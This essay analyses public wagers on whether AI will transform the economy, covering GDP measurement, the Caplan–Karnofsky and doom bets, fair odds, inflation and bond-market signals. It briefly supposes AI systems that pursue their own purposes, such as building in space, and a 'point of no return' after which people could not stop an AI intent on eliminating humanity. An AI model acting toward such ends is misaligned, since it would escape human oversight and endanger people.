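Korinek and McKelvey estimate that US spending on AI computing grew by more than 140 percent a year in 2024 and 2025. They also calculate an "AI GDP" by treating the AI sector as a separate country that imports electricity and labour and exports AI services. This AI GDP was about $250 billion in 2025, less than 1 percent of US GDP. After correcting for quality, they find that AI GDP grew by about 2,600 percent in both 2024 and 2025.

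If all of that improvement had passed directly into final goods and services, real GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. The two economists call this an upper bound. Adding 4 points to ordinary growth of about 2 percent gives about 6 percent, so correcting the figures could have pushed growth past a 5 percent threshold, but not past 10 or 15 percent.

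Economists had similar worries about the internet. Korinek and McKelvey cite two studies of the productivity slowdown that followed, and both found measurement errors that were too small to explain the slowdown. Korinek and McKelvey accept this and don't claim that AI is distorting headline GDP much today. They expect larger errors later because AI could replace workers, whereas earlier computers helped them. Better software is useful to an accountant only while the accountant has time to use it, a limit that an AI accountant doesn't have.

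However, AI that could replace nearly all workers would be hard to miss, as Cunningham himself argues in a draft essay, *Taking AGI Literally* (2026). He defines AGI as AI that can do every task any human can, including physical tasks through a robot. He then imagines 100 million human-equivalent AI workers in the United States, with the number doubling every year, and concludes that a standard economic model would "go crazy almost immediately".

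He calculates that doubling the effective workforce would raise GDP by a third. But with the labour share he assumes, two thirds of income, the model gives 2²ᐟ³ − 1, or about 59 percent. The workforce wouldn't double in the first year, though, because it also includes about 170 million humans. It would grow by 37 percent, from 270 to 370 million, which would raise output by about 23 percent before counting any new machines. Either figure would easily settle the August bet.

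Cunningham's doubts about GDP therefore matter most before full automation, when AI might write nearly all legal documents but build few houses. They could also matter later if people moved spending to new products that were slow to improve, which would hold down GDP growth, as in Baumol's cost disease.

Moll and Imas also concede that GDP may not fully capture what people gain from AI. Moll's bet is explicitly about GDP, so this doesn't weaken it, but it limits what he can claim if he wins. Official growth of 4 percent would be compatible with much larger gains in people's lives.

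Even if better statistics made a growth bet accurate, it could settle too late to serve as a warning. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* argues that people who worry about AI should care most about the "point of no return", which could come years before gross world product starts to rise.

### Growth before AI is useful

GDP can also rise before any transformation, because a data centre counts as investment while it is being built, whether or not anyone later finds a profitable use for it. Messer puts the largest cloud companies' spending on data centres, chips and power at more than $300 billion in 2025, and says growth would look weaker without that spending.

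Spending on data centres adds less to US GDP when some of the equipment is imported. If a company builds a $10 billion data centre with $6 billion of imported equipment, investment rises by $10 billion. Statisticians then subtract the $6 billion, because that equipment was produced abroad and counts towards other countries' GDP, so US GDP rises by $4 billion. In a bet on gross world product, the full $10 billion counts, since one country's imports are another's exports.

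Some AI investment might not appear in official figures. Slashdot's *Goldman Sachs* (2025) quotes a note in which the bank expected the figures to capture spending on data centres, servers and networking hardware, but to miss most investment in semiconductors and cloud computing unless the United States changed its methods.

Construction alone is unlikely to settle a bet with a high threshold. US GDP is about $30.8 trillion, so raising growth from 2 to 15 percent would take an extra $4 trillion of domestic output in one year. That increase over the previous year would be about 13 times the total that Messer says the cloud companies spent in 2025. Raising growth from 2 to 5 percent would take only about $0.9 trillion. This is another reason to prefer a 10 percent threshold, or to require several years of high growth, because a construction boom has to keep accelerating to keep growth high.

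### Caplan and Karnofsky's remedy

Caplan and Karnofsky dealt with these problems by letting Caplan overrule the official statistics. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if real gross world product is plausibly at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it, in any year through 2044. Otherwise, Caplan wins $1,000. The terms specify output "conceptually, as opposed to officially", and Caplan decides what is plausible.

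The bet has two thresholds because Karnofsky expects AI to change the world economy dramatically but doesn't know whether the change will be good or bad. He believes his side would have lost in every 20-year period of human history. Like deBoer's conditions, the thresholds don't mention AI, so Karnofsky would also win if a nuclear war halved world output.

Quadrupling in twenty years takes average growth of

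4¹ᐟ²⁰ − 1 ≈ 7.2 percent a year.

At 3 percent growth a year, roughly the recent pace, world output in 2044 would be only 1.8 times its 2024 level. If growth stayed at 3 percent until 2034, it would have to average 11.5 percent a year over the next ten years for output to reach four times its 2024 level by 2044. If growth stayed at 3 percent until 2039, it would have to average about 21 percent a year over the last five.

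Caplan's bet with Barnett tests something different, because Barnett wins only if growth exceeds 30 percent in a single year. If the world economy grew by 8 percent every year, Karnofsky would win and Barnett would lose. If it grew by 31 percent once and by 3 percent in every other year, Barnett would win, but Karnofsky would lose because output would be only 2.3 times its 2024 level. Karnofsky's threshold is the better test of whether AI has made the world much richer, and a recovery from a recession would not be enough to meet it.

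Caplan has promised to try to count "weird" production that official figures leave out. Karnofsky's example is AI systems that build huge amounts of stuff in space for their own purposes, without enriching or attacking humans. National accounts might exclude this production because the AI systems would not belong to any country and nobody would buy or use what they made.

The payment rises with US consumer prices. Once the result is clear, the loser has three months to pay and concede publicly. If either man dies or becomes incapacitated, neither pays, but a substitute judge still names a winner. Caplan chose Alex Tabarrok as the first substitute, followed by Maxwell Tabarrok and then Zixuan Ma.

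### A judge or a statistic

A judge can deal with problems that nobody foresaw in 2024, such as a new kind of free service, a change in how statisticians measure prices or the collapse of a statistical agency. Grilo and Manheim accepted whatever unemployment rate FRED reports, so they might have to settle their bet using a number that neither believes. A judge could also ask whether people have better homes and medical care, even if price indices don't reflect the improvement.

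Caplan calls himself "the judge in my own case" and says he is humbled by Karnofsky's trust. His record is mildly reassuring, since he graded GPT-4's midterm more generously than Barnett did, even though Barnett had bet on the AI. The money at stake is also small compared with the damage an obviously unfair ruling would do to Caplan's reputation as a bettor. A slightly unfair ruling is more likely and harder to detect. Someone who has argued for twenty years that AI is like electricity may sincerely find it implausible that output has quadrupled.

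The word "plausible" helps Karnofsky, since a claim can be plausible without being probable. But the terms don't specify how probable it has to be. If Caplan thought there was a 30 percent chance that output had quadrupled, he could reasonably rule either way.

"Conceptually" also leaves open which prices to use. In the example of the AI service whose use rises a hundredfold, output is nearly six times as high at old prices and only 5 percent higher at new ones. Both are legitimate calculations of real output. Karnofsky could argue that the old-price figure makes a fourfold rise plausible, and Caplan could answer that hardly anyone would have paid the old price for so much of the service. Better data wouldn't resolve this disagreement. They could have avoided it by agreeing to use a chained index, corrected for free services and missing production.

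A published statistic lets anyone check the result and estimate the odds along the way. Because Caplan judges this bet himself, forecasters have to predict both world output and his opinion of it. If he ruled against himself, other sceptics would probably find that more convincing than a World Bank figure, but a ruling in his own favour would persuade far fewer people.

### Energy use as a check

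Barnett's bet with Sanders avoids the problem of prices by counting energy use as well as output. Coyle and Poquiz consider national electricity production a useful indicator of AI use because it is easy to measure. But they expect chips and AI models to become more efficient, which would weaken the link between electricity production and AI use.

Electricity use is already a weak measure of AI's progress. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that between 2023 and 2025, the cost of powering US AI systems rose about fivefold, while their computing capacity rose nearly tenfold and real AI GDP rose 744-fold. High energy use doesn't show that AI is useful either, since a data centre uses electricity even if it never makes a profit.

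Energy use is better evidence of growth in the physical economy, because robots, factories, vehicles and new buildings all need energy and efficiency improves slowly. At its recent pace, world energy use would rise by 22 to 49 percent over twenty years. If it tripled while official output doubled, Caplan would have good reason to doubt the output figures. If it rose by only 40 percent, that would be strong evidence against a boom in robots and construction, but much weaker evidence against one in software, science or medical advice. Energy statistics would also miss Karnofsky's factories in space, unless someone measured the power they used.

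A bet like Caplan and Karnofsky's could use a judge only when output and energy figures didn't settle the result. Karnofsky would win if official real gross world product reached four times its 2024 level or fell to half of it. Caplan would win if output stayed between half and two and a half times that level and energy use stayed below twice its 2024 level. In any other case, including if there were no reliable figures, a judge with no stake in the bet would decide. Karnofsky would lose some protection, because Caplan would win if a transformation used little energy and barely changed official output.

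## How long a bet should run and how it should pay

Caplan and Karnofsky may have to wait until 2044 to settle their bet, while Grilo and Manheim will know their result in January 2028. A short bet can only test forecasts about the next few years. Extending the bet makes it possible to test almost any forecast about AI, but the result may come too late for anyone to use.

### What odds Alexander should accept

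Alexander gives AGI (for him, AI able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs) a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2027, a 50 percent chance by 2034 and a 75 percent chance by 2045. He gives the delay between AGI and AI actually doing half of those jobs a 25 percent chance of lasting less than three years and a 50 percent chance of lasting less than ten. He compares this to the personal computer, which took about 20 years to reach most jobs after it had become invaluable for them. AI has spread faster so far.

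Because of the delay, his 25 percent for 2027 doesn't commit him to betting at 3 to 1 that office employment will collapse that year. The chance that AI does half of knowledge work by a date *t* is

*P*(half by *t*) = Σ *P*(AGI arrives in year *a*) × *P*(delay is shorter than *t* − *a*),

where the sum covers every year *a* up to *t*. The formula treats the arrival date and the delay as independent. The table below also spreads each of Alexander's chances evenly over the years between his dates, and reads "by 2027" as the end of that year.

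DeBoer could lose his bet with much less automation than this. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, he would narrowly lose at the start of 2029, a year before cognitive employment is down by about a fifth. The middle row therefore shows the chance that AI does a fifth of knowledge work. It is based on the assumption that AI takes over work at a steady pace after AGI arrives, so it reaches a fifth in 40 percent of the time it needs to reach half.

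| Event | Chance by 14 February 2029 | Fair odds | Chance by 14 February 2036 | Fair odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI exists | 29% | 2.4 to 1 | 53% | 0.9 to 1 |
| AI does a fifth of knowledge work | 8% | 11 to 1 | At least 24% | At most 3.2 to 1 |
| AI does half of knowledge work | 4% | 23 to 1 | 19% | 4.3 to 1 |

The fair odds are the amount Alexander should stand to win for each dollar he stakes. At equal stakes, Alexander was right to refuse the 2029 date. A 2036 bet would also be a bad deal for him, unless it kept the limits deBoer set for a three-year bet, because ordinary growth could exceed them by 2036.

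These odds depend on the independence assumption. If AGI spreads fastest when it arrives earliest, the chances that AI does half of knowledge work rise to about 15 percent by 2029 and 34 percent by 2036. But Alexander's forecasts assume no nuclear war or similar catastrophe and no international pause on AI research. He thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause before the "point of no return", after which people could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity. He should ask for better odds than the table shows unless the bet returns the stakes if a pause happens.

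Alexander estimates how long after AGI the point of no return will come and how long it will take AI to do half of knowledge work, and he gives the same estimates for both. By those estimates, a bet that settles when AI does half of knowledge work has a roughly even chance of settling too late to serve as a warning.

### Comparing bets of different lengths

Two bets can have the same odds and still express very different expectations. If an event has a probability *P* of happening within *n* years, and the risk is the same every year until it happens, the yearly risk is

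*h* = 1 − (1 − *P*)¹ᐟⁿ.

The break-even probability in the August 2026 bet is 20 percent by the end of 2033, or about 3 percent a year, compared with about 1.1 percent a year for Barnett's 20 percent by 2043.

| Bet | Break-even probability | Years | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manheim against Grilo, unemployment | 33% | 2.6 | 14% |
| MacAskill and others against Moll and Ho, US growth | 20% | 7.4 | 3.0% |
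| Barnett against Sanders and Caplan, world growth | 20% | 19.5 | 1.1% |
| Karnofsky against Caplan, world output | 17% | 20 | 0.9% |

The yearly figures adjust for time but not for how hard each condition is to meet. Manheim's condition requires only a bad recession, while Barnett's requires growth at more than four times the world record.

Kling gives deBoer a 60 percent chance of winning over three years, which by the same formula implies a risk of losing of about 16 percent a year. At that rate, deBoer would have a 64 percent chance of losing over six years and 74 percent over eight. Kling expects "many or all" of the benchmarks to fall by then, which sounds stronger than those odds, so he probably expects the yearly risk to rise. He mentions students who already use OpenClaw, an AI agent program that hadn't existed a few weeks earlier, and thinks they will far outpace today's workers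 once they graduate. Their effect on national statistics would take longer than three years to appear.

People who expect AI progress to accelerate reject the assumption of constant risk, because they think a boom becomes more likely with each year that passes without one. The table compares constant risk with risk that doubles every two years, with both set to give a 20 percent chance of a boom by the end of 2033.

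| Chance of a boom by | Constant risk | Risk doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|
| February 2029 | 7% | 3% |
| End of 2033 | 20% | 20% |
| End of 2036 | 27% | 49% |
| Start of 2043 | 39% | More than 99% |

The doubling rate is arbitrary, but the example shows that someone could expect to lose every bet that ends in the 2020s and still be nearly certain of a boom by 2043. A sceptic who won a three-year bet against this person would learn almost nothing about their disagreement.

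The yearly risk of AGI could also fall. Alexander's figures imply that it is about 17 percent until the end of 2027 and about 6 percent after that. One of his arguments for later dates is that a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028 could slow progress. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, his probability of AGI by 2034 should fall from 50 to 33 percent. A short bet on AI's abilities would therefore test his forecast quite well, but a short bet on the economy would not.

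### Lower thresholds with earlier dates

Two people could make a series of smaller bets instead of one bet on a distant result. This would help in judging the sceptical view that AI does well on tests but badly in real jobs. AI agents would quickly refute that view if they replaced experienced programmers in large numbers, but each year they fail to do so adds only a little evidence for it.

The thresholds below get harder as the dates get later.

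| Settlement | The AI side wins if | Why this level |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2029 | Software developers aged 30 or over lose 15 percent of their share of US employment between 2025 and 2028 | A freeze on hiring beginners would not explain it |
| Early 2030 | The share of US workers in cognitive occupations falls by 8 percent between mid-2026 and the end of 2029 | It falls by about 3 percent in Anthropic's substantial scenario and 14 percent in the extreme one |
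| Early 2032 | US labour productivity rises by 15 percent over three years | This is nearly twice the pace of 2025 |
| Early 2034 | US real GDP per head rises 10 percent above its previous peak within a year | Nothing in the quarterly record since 1947 reaches it |
| 2043 | World output grows by more than 30 percent in a year | This is explosive growth |

Each bet should have its own stakes. If the AI side won everything when any one condition was met, and each condition had a 3 percent chance of a false alarm, the sceptic would have about a 14 percent chance of losing for reasons other than AI. Stakes on the early bets should be smaller, since a collapse in programming jobs could come from offshoring or another technology slump.

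Requiring unemployment and productivity to rise together does not fully rule out recessions. Both rose in the United States in 2009 and 2020, because companies cut staff faster than output.

### Inflation and stock-index units

A bet that runs for years also has to protect the payment from inflation. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* states every amount in August 2026 dollars and adjusts it by the US consumer price index when the bet settles. Without this adjustment, 3 percent annual inflation would reduce the value of the $10,000 that Moll could win in early 2034 to about $8,000.

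Indexing doesn't make up for the different dates on which the two sides can win. MacAskill would be paid as soon as a boom showed up in the data, but Moll has to wait until 2034. If MacAskill won in mid-2030 and invested the $40,000 at 3 percent above inflation, he would have about $44,000 by 2034. That would make his effective odds about 4.4 to 1 rather than 4 to 1, and lower the break-even probability to about 18 percent.

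Barnett and Sanders instead tied their stakes to the value of a stock market fund, so the payment keeps up with what the winner could have earned by investing. The debt is also easy to cover, because Sanders can buy $4,000 worth of the fund at the start and hand it over if he loses.

The choice of unit can change the odds. Suppose that by settlement the fund is worth five times as much in real terms if there is an AI boom, and twice as much if there isn't. Barnett would win $20,000 in the boom and lose $2,000 otherwise, so his odds are 10 to 1 in purchasing power, and his break-even probability falls from 20 to 9 percent. The odds are still 4 to 1 in shares, and someone who would have kept all their savings in the fund anyway may prefer to measure the bet that way.

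### When money is worth least to the winner

People who bet on rapid growth collect when everyone is richer, which is when they need the money least. Economists often assume that doubling a person's income halves the value to them of an extra dollar. If a bettor at 4 to 1 would be *k* times as rich in a boom as without one, the break-even probability becomes

*p* = 1 / (1 + 4/*k*).

If the boom made the bettor twice as rich, *p* would be 33 percent instead of 20. If it made them five times as rich, it would be 56 percent. Someone could therefore believe explosive growth had a 50 percent chance and still sensibly refuse odds of 4 to 1.

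The problem is smaller when a bet settles at the start of a boom. If MacAskill's side were only 30 percent richer than they would otherwise have been, the break-even probability would be about 25 percent. The size of the problem also depends on who is betting. A programmer who lost their job in the boom might badly need the money, so a bet on fast growth would work as insurance for them, as Manheim's bet on unemployment does for him.

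The other bettors would receive their winnings in cash, but if MacAskill won, Moll would send the $40,000 to a charity working on AI safety or other risks to humanity's survival. However, an AI safety charity probably needs money more before a boom than after it has begun.

Paying in advance would solve this. Suppose Moll gave MacAskill's charity $40,000 now and MacAskill promised to repay him in early 2034 if no boom had happened. With a return of 3 percent a year above inflation, the repayment that keeps the odds at 4 to 1 would be

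(40,000 + 10,000) × 1.03⁷·⁵ ≈ $62,400

in 2026 dollars. MacAskill would lose the equivalent of $10,000 today if he was wrong, and the charity would have had the $40,000 while it could still make a difference. The disadvantage falls on Moll, who would have to trust MacAskill for $62,400 instead of $10,000.

### Bets on the end of the world

Someone who expects AI to kill everyone has to be paid in advance, since nobody can collect afterwards. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made such a bet with Caplan in 2017. Caplan gave him $100, and Yudkowsky will owe Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by the start of 2030.

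Grilo modelled a larger bet on theirs and describes it in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (2024). His opponent, Greg Colbourn, thought AGI was at most five years away and had about a 90 percent chance of causing doom. Grilo puts the yearly risk of human extinction at about one in ten million. He gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, to Grilo or an organisation of his choice in January 2028.

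Grilo could have invested the €10,000 instead. He assumed a return of 5 percent a year above inflation, the average for global shares from 1900 to 2022, over the 3.67 years of the bet. His break-even chance of receiving the payment is then

10,000 × 1.05³·⁶⁷ / 20,000 ≈ 0.60.

He expected to receive about 90 percent of the money on average, so he thought the bet was well worth making. Almost all of his risk was that Colbourn might not pay.

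For Colbourn, the bet works like a loan. He gets €10,000 and repays twice as much in real terms, which is an interest rate of

2¹ᐟ³·⁶⁷ − 1 ≈ 21 percent a year

above inflation. Yudkowsky also promised to pay back double, but over 13 years, so his rate is only about 5.5 percent.

Several readers told Colbourn that he had made a bad bet even if he was right about AI. They said he should have borrowed from whoever charged the least, because an ordinary loan also never has to be repaid if everyone dies. Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10 percent interest, though the rate might rise above 15 percent. At a constant 15 percent, he would owe about €16,700 in January 2028, whereas under the bet he will owe Grilo about €22,300 if inflation is 3 percent.

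The readers were right about the price, but Colbourn had other reasons to bet. He mainly wanted to show he was serious, and he thought money for PauseAI in 2024 was worth more than twice as much as money in 2028. One reader objected that if people accept financially bad bets for publicity, their bets are weaker evidence of what they believe. That applies here, because Colbourn put the chance of surviving the next five years at about 50 percent, and a 21 percent interest rate makes him look more certain of doom than that.

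### Honour or escrow

Grilo has no security for his €20,000. One reader offered to make a similar bet if Colbourn pledged something like a building. Colbourn asked how to do that, because he had heard that courts wouldn't enforce such a contract. Having a third party hold the cash would be safer for Grilo but would defeat the purpose of the bet, because if Colbourn had €20,000 to lock up, he could have given €10,000 of it to PauseAI himself.

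Another reader thought it irrational to trust anyone who really expected the world to end, because such a person has little reason to protect their savings or reputation. Colbourn answered that he would honour the bet even if he thought the chance of doom was over 90 percent, because people who damage shared goods for short-term gain caused the danger.

The August 2026 bettors also rely on honour rather than escrow. They could lock up the money, but doing so would be expensive. If Ho put his $200,000 into inflation-protected government bonds at about 2.8 percent a year instead of shares at Grilo's 5 percent, he would expect to have about $42,000 less by the end of 2033, and he can win only $50,000. Holding shares in escrow would avoid this cost, but their value could fall below what he owed unless the stakes were also set in shares.

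Relying on honour seems good enough when well-known people bet sums they can afford. The case for it is weakest with Ho, because his possible loss is large and the two people he would owe have only his reputation to rely on.

### Betting through interest rates

Anyone who expects transformative AI can also bet on it by trading government bonds. They don't need to find an opponent or trust one to pay, and they don't have to wait for the boom, because bond prices move as soon as other investors start to expect it too.

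Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, in *AGI and the EMH*, argued in January 2023 that investors were not expecting transformative AI any time soon. (EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect all public information.) They start from a standard equation for the real interest rate, the rate after subtracting inflation:

*r* = *ρ* + *σg*.

Here *g* is the expected growth rate, *ρ* is how strongly people prefer to consume now rather than later, partly because they might die, and *σ* is how much they dislike uneven consumption over time. People who expect to become much richer or die soon have less reason to save, so fewer people want to lend and interest rates rise. With *ρ* at 1 percent and *σ* at 1, raising growth from 2 to 30 percent would raise the real interest rate from 3 to 31 percent.

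Because a boom is uncertain, Chow and colleagues also built a model in which transformative AI has some chance of arriving each year. When it does, there is a 15 percent chance of human extinction and an 85 percent chance that growth jumps to 30 percent. The table compares the model's results with the yearly risk from the earlier formula.

| Chance of transformative AI | Yearly risk | Rise in the 30-year real interest rate |
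|---|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5% | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1% | 1.1 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.7% | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 12.9% | 13.0 points |

The two columns are nearly the same because a bond is worthless after extinction, and its fixed payment hardly matters to an owner made very rich by years of explosive growth. Lenders therefore treat transformative AI much like a borrower's default and ask for extra interest roughly equal to the yearly risk of it.

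This lets readers compare bond prices with the bets. MacAskill's side breaks even if the risk is about 3 percent a year. If bond investors saw that risk and expected it to continue, the 30-year real rate should be about 3 percentage points higher than it would be without AI. The actual rate was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022 and, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026), 3.19 percent on 23 November 2026.

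That is a rise of 1.6 points. If AI explained all of the rise and none of the 2022 rate, investors would see a risk of about 1.6 percent a year, or 11 percent by the end of 2033. But AI probably explains much less. Financial Express' *AI boom blamed for 20% of US bond yield surge* reports an estimate by the bank ING that AI caused about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term rates, roughly 70 percent of it through expectations of faster growth. If the same shares applied to the whole rise since 2022, expectations of faster growth from AI would account for about 0.2 points, which implies less than a 2 percent chance by the end of 2033. Bond investors therefore seem to agree with Moll, though the comparison is rough because his bet needs only one year of 15 percent growth.

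### Why rates have risen, and whether they should

Government deficits are the main rival explanation. Mint's *Inflation isn’t causing the bond selloff. Blame this instead* calculates that real rates account for about 92 percent of the rise in the 10-year rate between late February and September 2026. It attributes this to government debt and heavy borrowing by companies, some of it to pay for AI. If AI companies push up rates by borrowing for data centres, that shows they are investing a lot, but not that bond buyers expect explosive growth.

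In early November 2026, investors sold AI shares because they feared tighter rules on data centres. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, points out that long-term interest rates hardly moved. He argues that rates should have fallen if AI had been driving them up, so he blames deficits. This is only one week of evidence, but it fits ING's view that AI is a minor cause of the rise in rates.

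The 30-year real rate has risen 1.6 points since the end of 2022. Chow and colleagues note that it had returned to roughly its pre-pandemic level by then, so the rise is not just a recovery from the pandemic low. Measuring from the end of 2021, when the rate was −0.6 percent, would make the rise look more than twice as large, but would be misleading. Richter (2026), in *30-Year Treasury Yield still 5.06%, 30-Year TIPS Yield Highest since 2010 Reintroduction*, attributes that low rate to the Federal Reserve, which had bought a large part of the small market in inflation-protected bonds during the pandemic.

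Other economists question whether transformative AI should raise interest rates at all. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". For example, people who expect cheap software and medicine but even more expensive houses might keep saving for a house.

A stronger objection comes from Caleb Maresca of New York University, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In his model, AI automates most human labour and growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, but the interest rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero. The extra return investors demand for holding shares instead of safe assets rises from 6 to over 20 percent. This can happen, for example, when workers who fear losing their wages put more money into safe bonds. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation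 Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), reached the opposite conclusion. In that model, people compete for wealth before AI arrives because their wealth will determine how much AI labour they control, and this competition pushes rates up.

Chow and colleagues anticipated part of the objection about inequality. They argue that wealthy investors have the most influence on interest rates, so rates would rise even if only a rich minority expected to gain. This doesn't fully answer Maresca, because in his model the gains from AI also make safe assets more attractive to the people who expect to lose.

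Direct evidence is mixed too. Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* found that long-term interest rates on US bonds fell around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) replicates this result and puts the combined fall at about 1.5 percentage points, but it also finds that rates typically rose by about 0.1 points around the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. With those releases included, the total effect is hard to distinguish from zero. If investors disagree about whether AI news should raise or lower interest rates, the level of rates is weak evidence about when they expect a boom.

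Chow and colleagues suggest that people who disagree with the market bet against long-term bonds. In their example, a fund of long-term inflation-protected bonds would lose about 60 percent of its value if rates rose by 3 percentage points. By the same ratio, the rise of 1.6 points since 2022 would have cut its value by roughly 32 percent. Someone who bet against the fund at the end of 2022 would probably have made money before interest and fees, even if government borrowing caused nearly all of the rise in rates. A written bet on GDP pays much later, but government borrowing alone could hardly cause it to pay out.

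## What winning or losing would show

Like a bet against bonds, a written bet can reward people for the wrong reasons, and people who are right about AI can still lose it.

If no quarter up to the end of 2033 met the condition of the August 2026 bet, MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen would have been wrong about the threshold and the deadline. The theory behind the bet, that an economy grows explosively once it can copy its workers, could still be right if the growth came later. Losing would also be weak evidence of poor judgement, because they need only a 20 percent chance of winning to break even. If their true chance was 25 percent, the bet was a good one, even though they would lose it three times out of four.

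### How far a result should move a belief

Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how much a result should change someone's mind. If *P*(*T*) is the probability they gave to a theory *T* before seeing a result *E*, their new probability should be

*P*(*T* | *E*) = *P*(*E* | *T*) *P*(*T*) / [*P*(*E* | *T*) *P*(*T*) + *P*(*E* | not *T*) (1 − *P*(*T*))].

*P*(*E* | *T*) is the chance of the result if the theory is true, and *P*(*E* | not *T*) is its chance if the theory is false.

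Take someone who sees a 30 percent chance that AI will eventually transform the economy. If it will, they think there is an 80 percent chance that 2029 is still quiet, with growth and unemployment in their usual ranges. If it won't, they put the chance of a quiet 2029 at 99 percent. (These inputs are illustrative, as are those in the examples that follow.) After a quiet 2029, their probability of an eventual transformation should be

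0.30 × 0.80 / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.99) ≈ 26 percent.

A sceptic's win in a bet on 2029 would change this person's estimate by only four points, compared with 60 for an upheaval that year.

| Result | Chance if a transformation is coming | Chance if it isn't | 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quiet 2029 | 80% | 99% | 26% |
| An upheaval in 2029 | 20% | 1% | 90% |
| A year of 15% growth by the end of 2033 | 25% | 0.5% | 96% |
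| No such year | 75% | 99.5% | 24% |

The imbalance doesn't mean that the person is biased towards AI. They gave a quiet 2029 a probability of 93 percent, so it would hardly surprise them. If they weight the two possible new probabilities by how likely each outcome is, the average is the 30 percent they started with.

A quiet year also barely narrows the gap between two opponents' estimates. With the same inputs, a believer who starts at 80 percent would fall to 76 percent after a quiet 2029, and a sceptic who starts at 5 percent would fall to 4 percent. A year of 15 percent growth would raise the sceptic to 72 percent and the believer to more than 99 percent.

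The person with the 30 percent prior should bet on Moll's side. Their chance of a 15 percent year by the end of 2033 is only

0.30 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.005 ≈ 8 percent,

well below the 20 percent that MacAskill's side needs. Someone can therefore take transformative AI seriously and still bet against it, as long as they expect it late.

Losing a bet counts much more against a theory that predicts early dates, and a forecaster who wants credit for a bold date should accept that. Suppose this person had thought that a transformation, if it came at all, had an 80 percent chance of producing a year of 15 percent growth by 2033. If no such year occurred, their probability of a transformation would fall from 30 to 8 percent.

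The wording of a bet also affects how strong the evidence from a win is. Suppose a badly written clause let a rebound from a slump count as growth, raising the chance of a false alarm from 0.5 to 5 percent. A win for the fast-growth side would then raise the 30 percent prior to only 68 percent instead of 96.

### Causes other than AI

Despite its title, *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* does not mention AI in its condition for winning, so Moll and Ho could lose the bet because of a wartime boom.

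This is a small weakness in a bet on very fast growth, because so few other things could cause such growth, but a much larger one in a bet on unemployment. The yearly average US unemployment rate exceeded 8 percent in eight of the 78 years from 1948 to 2025, each time because of a recession or the pandemic. Suppose AI has a 5 percent chance of pushing the 2027 average above 8 percent and, independently, something else has a 7 percent chance of doing so. The total chance is about 11.7 percent, and AI would be a cause in only 5/11.7, or 43 percent, of the cases in which Manheim wins.

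Bettors could add a clause saying that the AI side wins only if AI was the main cause, but a judge would have to decide whether it was, because no statistical agency publishes a series on causes. Even economists with payroll records for millions of workers still disagree about whether AI or higher interest rates explain the weak employment of young people in jobs exposed to AI. If the judge wanted firm proof, the clause would favour the sceptic.

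Under the clause, the wrong side could also win. In one of the outcomes Manheim expected, the AI companies do badly and the stock market crashes. If the crash caused a recession, AI would be the main cause of the unemployment. A judge would then have to award the win to the side that expected AI to replace workers, even though it had not replaced them.

Government policy can produce misleading wins for sceptics. If the United States banned large new data centres and growth stayed at 2 percent, both Caplan and Moll would be on course to win their growth bets. This would support Caplan's argument that politics would hold AI back. But Moll and Imas rely more on the work that AI can't do, and a ban wouldn't test that argument.

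Bettors can do better by using numerical rules to exclude particular causes, as the peak rule excludes rebounds. They can also compare groups of workers. In US figures from 1992 to 2025, people with a bachelor's degree always had a lower unemployment rate than people with only a high school diploma, including in recessions. AI that replaced office workers first could reverse that order. A bet that graduates will have the higher rate for a full year would not need anyone to judge the cause and would rarely produce a false alarm. The two sides could still ask for an opinion on the cause after settling the bet.

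### The Simon–Ehrlich wager

The best-known bet about the human future shows how people can read too much into a result. The biologist Paul Ehrlich had warned in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that a growing population would exhaust the world's resources. The economist Julian Simon thought people would find substitutes and new supplies, and he let Ehrlich choose any raw materials for the bet and any date more than a year away.

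Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. In September 1980 they took $200 worth of each on paper, $1,000 in total, and agreed with Simon to compare inflation-adjusted prices ten years later. Simon would pay the difference if the basket cost more, and Ehrlich would pay it if the basket cost less. All five metals became cheaper in real terms, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

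Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, report that most environmental economics textbooks tell this story, and that some people treat it as proof that scarcity is not a serious problem. They calculated how the bet would have turned out in every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008. Ehrlich would have won in 61.6 percent of the 99 periods, with an average return of 12.8 percent. The decade he bet on was among the 15 worst for him, and the one from 1998 to 2008 was the best.

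Metal prices also depend on much besides scarcity. Kiel and colleagues list recessions, speculation, cartels and political trouble in mining countries. For example, an international council had held up the price of tin by buying surplus metal. The price collapsed in autumn 1985 because the council ran out of money, not because anyone had discovered a substitute.

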